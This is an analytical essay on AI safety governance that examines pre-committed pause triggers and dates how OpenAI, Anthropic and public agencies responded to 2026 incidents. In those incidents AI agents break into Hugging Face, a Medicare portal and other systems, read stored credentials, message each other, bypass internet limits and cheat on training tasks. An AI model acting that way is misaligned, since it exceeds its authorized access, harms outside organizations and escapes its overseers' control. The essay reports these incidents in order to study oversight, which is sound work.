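The 30-minute rule is a pre-committed trigger, a condition agreed in advance that sets off a stated action. The people who write it can spend weeks debating its downsides beforehand, so no further discussion is needed when the condition is met.

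In the network-attack example, a company might agree to switch off early customers' access whenever the model succeeds in at least three of twenty runs. Before adopting that rule, the company can work out how often it would lead to the wrong decision. Suppose a true success rate of 5% would be harmless and 20% would be dangerous.

| Successes in twenty runs that trigger a stop | False alarm at a true rate of 5% | Miss at a true rate of 20% |
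|---|---|---|
| 2 | 26% | 7% |
| 3 | 8% | 21% |
| 4 | 2% | 41% |

A trigger of three is about as accurate as one of the five reviewers in the earlier calculation, but it works as soon as the last run ends. The policy body chooses the row based on how bad it thinks a miss would be. It can also pay for more runs, which would reduce both kinds of error.

A trigger can't cover a danger nobody foresaw. Staff who want to avoid a stop may also test the model less thoroughly, so the people who run the tests shouldn't be the ones who lose money when a release is late. A trigger can also leave too much to be decided later. In 2023 OpenAI promised to deploy only models whose risk, after safeguards, scored "medium" or lower. The 2025 version of its framework replaced that limit with a vaguer "sufficiently minimize" test, which people have to apply at the last moment. For the most dangerous level, Critical,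 OpenAI required safeguards during development but expected to revise the framework before any model reached that level, which leaves much of the deliberation until time is shortest.

OpenAI also allows itself to lower its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable ones. It would first have to confirm the release rigorously, acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's and conclude that overall risk would not rise meaningfully. These are serious conditions, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them.

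Coggins, Daniell and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, examined which actions the framework demands, encourages, allows or refuses, and concluded that it doesn't guarantee any practice for reducing risk. Like many non-binding rules, the framework can still influence what staff do. But if the action a trigger calls for is optional, the trigger saves no time, because in an emergency somebody will argue against taking it.

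### The pause Anthropic no longer promises

Anthropic had the best-known trigger in the industry. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, no longer contains that promise, as PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* reported.

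According to GovAI, Anthropic's main reason for the change was a collective action problem. The risk of catastrophe depends on what every leading developer does, and Anthropic argues that it would fall behind if it slowed down alone. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, made a similar argument to *TIME*.

Whether this is a good argument depends on what competitors do during the pause. Suppose four companies each have a model with a 1% chance of causing a disaster within a year, for a combined risk of about 3.9%. If one company pauses and nothing else changes, the risk falls to 3.0%. But if its customers and researchers move to the other three, and this raises each one's risk by a third, the total returns to 3.9%. Nobody knows how large that effect would be. It is probably smaller for a short pause in releasing one model than for a long pause in training, and the old promise covered both.

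In Anthropic's own account, which Mowshowitz summarizes, its policy led to stronger safeguards and encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write frameworks, but it didn't produce agreement about how dangerous particular models were. A trigger is hard to apply when people can't agree on whether its condition has been met. Anthropic could have addressed this by saying in advance who would decide and what would happen while the answer was unclear.

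Mowshowitz's main complaint is that people had relied on the promise when they made important decisions. A company is also most likely to drop a trigger when it expects the trigger to go off, which is when outsiders need it most.

In November 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security work could keep up, according to Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company's shares rose on the news. One day of trading is weak evidence, and delaying a release costs less than halting training, but the rise suggests that a pause doesn't have to ruin a company.

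So a company can stop without having promised to, but without a promise, outsiders can't predict when it will stop or on what evidence it will start again. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the essay that announced the pause, Anthropic's chief executive wrote that much depends on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold back a model when something looks wrong (Amodei, 2026). He also proposed principles for legislation. A legal requirement would answer the company's objection, since its competitors would have to stop under the same conditions.

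Until there is such a law, companies could make their triggers harder to withdraw. A company might promise that any weakening will take effect only after six months, and never while a model is close to the threshold. It could also promise to pause on the condition that the other leading developers accept the same trigger. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic intends to publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development, which would be a natural place for such a conditional promise.

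## Checking designs against the AI agent incidents of 2026

Several real incidents in 2026 show where governance designs lose time. AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own with tools such as a web browser, got into other organizations' computers while OpenAI and Anthropic were training or testing them. Anyone judging a design can date five points in a case like this:

1. Event: the dangerous behavior or the harm begins.
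2. Detection: someone at the responsible organization notices it.
3. Notification: the people who can order a stop hear about it.
4. First protective action: someone limits the danger, for example by pausing a test or taking a website offline.
5. Binding decision: someone with the authority gives an order that stands until somebody changes it.

Only the time after a governance body learns of an attack shows how quickly it deliberates. If a company takes two months to notice an attack, its monitoring is too weak, and a faster voting rule would not have shortened that delay. If engineers know about the attack for a month before they tell anyone who can act, the company's internal reporting is too slow.

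The points can come in a different order. On-call staff may pause a model before they wake the chief executive, and the leadership can then take longer to deliberate because the model is already off. If a company can't say who ordered a stop or when, perhaps nobody had clear authority to order one.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face between July 11 and 13. OpenAI published a technical report on August 26 with a log that gives the times of several of the five points to the minute.

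| Point | Date (UTC) |
|---|---|
| Event: agents first get confidential data from Hugging Face | July 11, 04:38 |
| Detection: a monitoring tool raises an alert | July 19, 12:03 |
| Notification: OpenAI's leadership hears of it | Not in the log |
| First protective action: staff begin stopping the tests | July 19, 17:37 |
| Binding decision: OpenAI stops all training and use of the main model involved | July 25 |

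Detection took more than eight days, and the first stop came about five and a half hours later. Even if OpenAI's staff spent all of those hours deliberating, deliberation took up less than 3% of the total time.

A quicker decision on July 19 would have come too late to help Hugging Face. The company had ended the attack itself two days after detecting it, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report relayed in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. But a quicker decision would have helped OpenAI, because the agents were by then attacking its own systems. Between the alert and the first stop, they read 956 entries in OpenAI's store of keys and credentials.

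OpenAI had also noticed the behavior much earlier. Around May 26, an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, a monitoring alert led responders to a cybersecurity test in which agents were doing something similar, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. On July 5, after a software service crashed, responders found that agents had taken control of it. The responders shut the service down that day and repaired it. Testing resumed on July 7, and agents were back on the internet at 12:06 a.m. on July 8.

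OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the agents' messages when they made that repair, although the people who responded on June 27 did. If June 27 counts as the date of detection, OpenAI knew of the problem two weeks before the attack. In that case, the delay resulted from a piece of bad advice and a failure to pass on information.

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face said in its *Security incident disclosure* that an autonomous AI system had attacked it. The company also told law enforcement, without knowing whose system it was, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer worried about its own data. On July 20, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and the two companies worked out that they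 were probably investigating the same attack.

The on-call staff are the only people documented as advising on whether to stop the tests, and OpenAI does not say who accepted their advice in June. In *OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation*, OpenAI (2026) said the board's Safety and Security Committee was overseeing the review of the incident. The technical report says the company's safety governance process, which includes the Safety Advisory Group, covered the investigation and repairs, but not that either body recommended or ordered a stop. One planned reform is to "clarify decision rights" over pausing and restarting, which suggests that staff had been unsure who held them.

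Outsiders have checked only part of this history. OpenAI asked METR and another research group, Redwood Research, to examine the events of July 7 to 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period excludes the June advice and the July 19 response, so OpenAI is the only source for the dates that matter most for judging its decisions.

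### The Medicare portal

In June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* gives a day-by-day account of what happened afterwards, based on almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages released in parliament on November 23.

The agent got in at around 4 or 5 a.m. on June 19 in eastern Australia, when it was still June 18 in the United States. OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on September 10, Australian time. The gap is 83 days when both dates are in Australian time. Counting from the American date gives 84 because it mixes time zones.

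OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by August 12, after reviewing billions of training and test runs. Detection took up to 54 of the 83 days, and OpenAI knew about the breach for at least the other 29. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry on October 6 that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* quotes him as saying OpenAI had learned that it was better to inform people "even with partial information".

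KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that Kwon also said staff had seen the breach as a technical matter and looked for technical counterparts to contact. Establishing what the agent had read was technical work, but apparently nobody passed the question of whether a government should know about it to someone who would have recognized that it wasn't technical. Altman met Australia's deputy prime minister on September 1 and the breach did not come up, according to a *Guardian Australia* report relayed in Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei*. Altman may not have known about the breach.

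The government also lost time. OpenAI had emailed a public tip address that staff checked once a day, and they saw the message about 35 hours after it arrived. They began checking the claim after the weekend, on Monday, September 14, and took the portal offline at 6 p.m. on Tuesday. The offices of the prime minister and several other ministers heard about the incident on Saturday, September 19.

The roles in this case are fairly clear. The agency's security staff and testers established that the weakness was real, and its executives decided to take the portal offline, two days before they briefed their minister's advisers. Waiting for the minister would have left the portal open longer. Australia's AI Safety Institute, which was set up to advise on such dangers, had no part because nobody told it until September 19. When a ministerial aide asked that day whether the agency had involved the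 institute, the agency's security chief said no and offered to contact it the following week.

No Australian body made a binding decision about OpenAI. The government set up a task force, and it is considering mandatory reporting of AI incidents and a safety law in 2027.

### Anthropic's paused tests

Anthropic has published much less about its decisions. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), dated August 31, says OpenAI's disclosure prompted the company to look for similar incidents of its own. On July 30, Anthropic reported three cases in which its models had gained access to real systems because an outside tester's environment was mistakenly connected to the internet. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) dates the faulty tests to April, so detection may have taken about three months. Anthropic had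 generally reviewed only a sample of test transcripts, and only after the tests ended.

The company then paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and briefly paused its own tests. It also paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. It doesn't say when any of these pauses began, so outsiders can't work out how long it deliberated. It also doesn't say who recommended or ordered them. The vetoes in its Responsible Scaling Policy cover major advances in capability, not decisions to halt a test.

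### OpenAI's pauses in August and September

OpenAI's fastest documented decision of the year concerned Astra, a model it was preparing for release. On August 7, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had concluded "last night" that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. The evaluations had taken a few days. OpenAI slowed Astra's development and voluntarily told the White House, an official said in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The company could move quickly partly because its rules already specified how to treat a model when testing was inconclusive.

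The two-week training pause that OpenAI announced on August 18 is harder to date because OpenAI gave no starting date. OpenAI described the pause in the past tense, and if it had ended by then, it began by August 4. It covered reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release. OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold for longer and restarted it on August 28, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). OpenAI did not say in either announcement which body ordered the pause or approved the restart.

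At about the same time, Anthropic said it did not need to pause its most capable models as long as it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Both companies had seen their agents break into other organizations, but they disagreed on the policy question of how much to stop in response.

OpenAI stopped work on its models again in September. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026) reports that on September 20 an agent in a training run contacted an outside chatbot without permission, and OpenAI stopped that run. By September 25, it had said it would pause all other training, testing and use involving tools for its most capable models. By this account, the wider decision took at most five days. But *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models* (Associated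 Press, 2026) connects the pause to agents that had probed US government websites during the summer. If the pause was a response to those agents, it took weeks or months.

On September 28, Reuters relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of its tasks. Four weeks earlier, OpenAI had called the original Astra its most aligned model yet, because it was far more likely than the older GPT-5.6 Sol to respect security restrictions and stay within its authorized scope. In separate tests that tempted models to attack nearby systems, Astra never did so, while GPT-5.6 Sol did in 56% of cases. A good result for one version is weak evidence about the next, so a company should not extend an approval to a new version without new tests.

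Apparently OpenAI has not said whether its chief executive or the board's safety committee decided to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra.

### How public authorities compared

| Who | When they knew | What they did | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (Hugging Face) | July 19 | Began stopping the tests | 5½ hours |
| Hugging Face | When it detected the attack | Ended the attack | 2 days |
| OpenAI (Medicare) | By August 12 | Told the agency on September 10 | At least 4 weeks |
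| Services Australia | September 11 | Took the portal offline on September 15 | 4 days |
| European Commission | By early August | Had only requested information by December 4 | 4 months and counting |

These times are for different tasks. Services Australia could switch off its own website, while the Commission needed evidence from companies on another continent about attacks that were already over. Even so, organizations acted within days when they controlled the system in danger, and much more slowly when they had to inform others or make them act.

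OpenAI has since become faster at reporting incidents. When an agent got into a New South Wales government system, the company told the state within 48 hours, according to KBC, because it now monitors models in real time during training. So the improvement came from both quicker detection and a new willingness to share incomplete findings.

### What caused the delays

Late detection caused the longest delays in the Hugging Face, Medicare and Anthropic cases, followed by withheld information. OpenAI did not disclose the Medicare breach for at least 29 days, and a 72-hour deadline starting on August 12 would have shortened that delay by 26 days. Australian officials were also reluctant to publicize the breach. The agency's security chief planned to ask OpenAI not to announce it without mutual agreement. Until someone announced it, other agencies had no reason to check their own portals.

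Deliberation seems to have caused little delay inside the companies, where a chief executive can decide alone. Their speed is not evidence of how fast a council of 40 governments would act. The European Commission's slow progress is the closest test of a public body, but lawyers dispute whether the AI Act covers internal tests, so a lack of authority may have caused as much of the delay as deliberation did.

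One decision was made too quickly, on June 27, when OpenAI's on-call staff had a genuine warning and let the test continue. Anthropic describes a similar mistake, in which human reviewers dismissed automated warnings about flawed training environments as false alarms. In either case, waiting for a second opinion would have done little harm if the activity had been paused. At the error rates used earlier, a single reviewer wrongly clears 20% of real dangers. If two independent reviewers both had to clear a warning, they would let through only 4%, but false alarms would rise from 10% to 19%.

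OpenAI's 30-minute rule for serious alerts would have required a pause by about 12:33 on July 19, two hours before the agents reached the company's keys and credentials. But staff only later connected that day's alert with the cybersecurity tests, so they might have had to stop much of the research environment without knowing which part was dangerous. On June 27 they did know which part it was, and the rule might have prevented the attack on Hugging Face altogether if the June alert counted as serious.

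A law that only required an off switch would have changed much less. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in the US Congress in July, would require companies to keep the ability to shut down, slow or suspend their models, according to Rep. Ted Lieu's office. OpenAI had that ability and used it on July 5 to take the affected service offline within hours, but the people in charge did not understand what the agents had been doing.

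### Stops that were too narrow or too broad

The repair of July 5 and 6 was too narrow because it fixed the software but let the same kind of agents continue. By July 23, OpenAI had reported shutting down all work with the family of models behind the attack, but on July 29 it found another version still running. An order to stop a model should therefore come with a list of every copy and a named person who confirms that each one is off.

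After July 20, OpenAI paused all use of its advanced models in research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools with internet access, then decided case by case what could restart. The company says its new security standards brought "great cost and delays" to its research. Much of the paused work was unrelated to the attack, and some of it was safety research. When Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests, it also stopped the work of some of the people most likely to find the next problem.

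Anthropic's earlier measures were better targeted. In February it noticed a model learning to cheat on its training tasks and went back to a version from before the behavior appeared, losing three days of training. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of them. It knew of no attack on outsiders at the time, and it could choose narrow measures because it knew roughly where the problem was.

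OpenAI did not have that knowledge on July 20, so a broad stop was reasonable. It limited the disruption by restoring a restricted way to run code fairly quickly. It also moved safety and alignment work to the new, more secure environments first. Otherwise the pause would have held up the research needed to end it.
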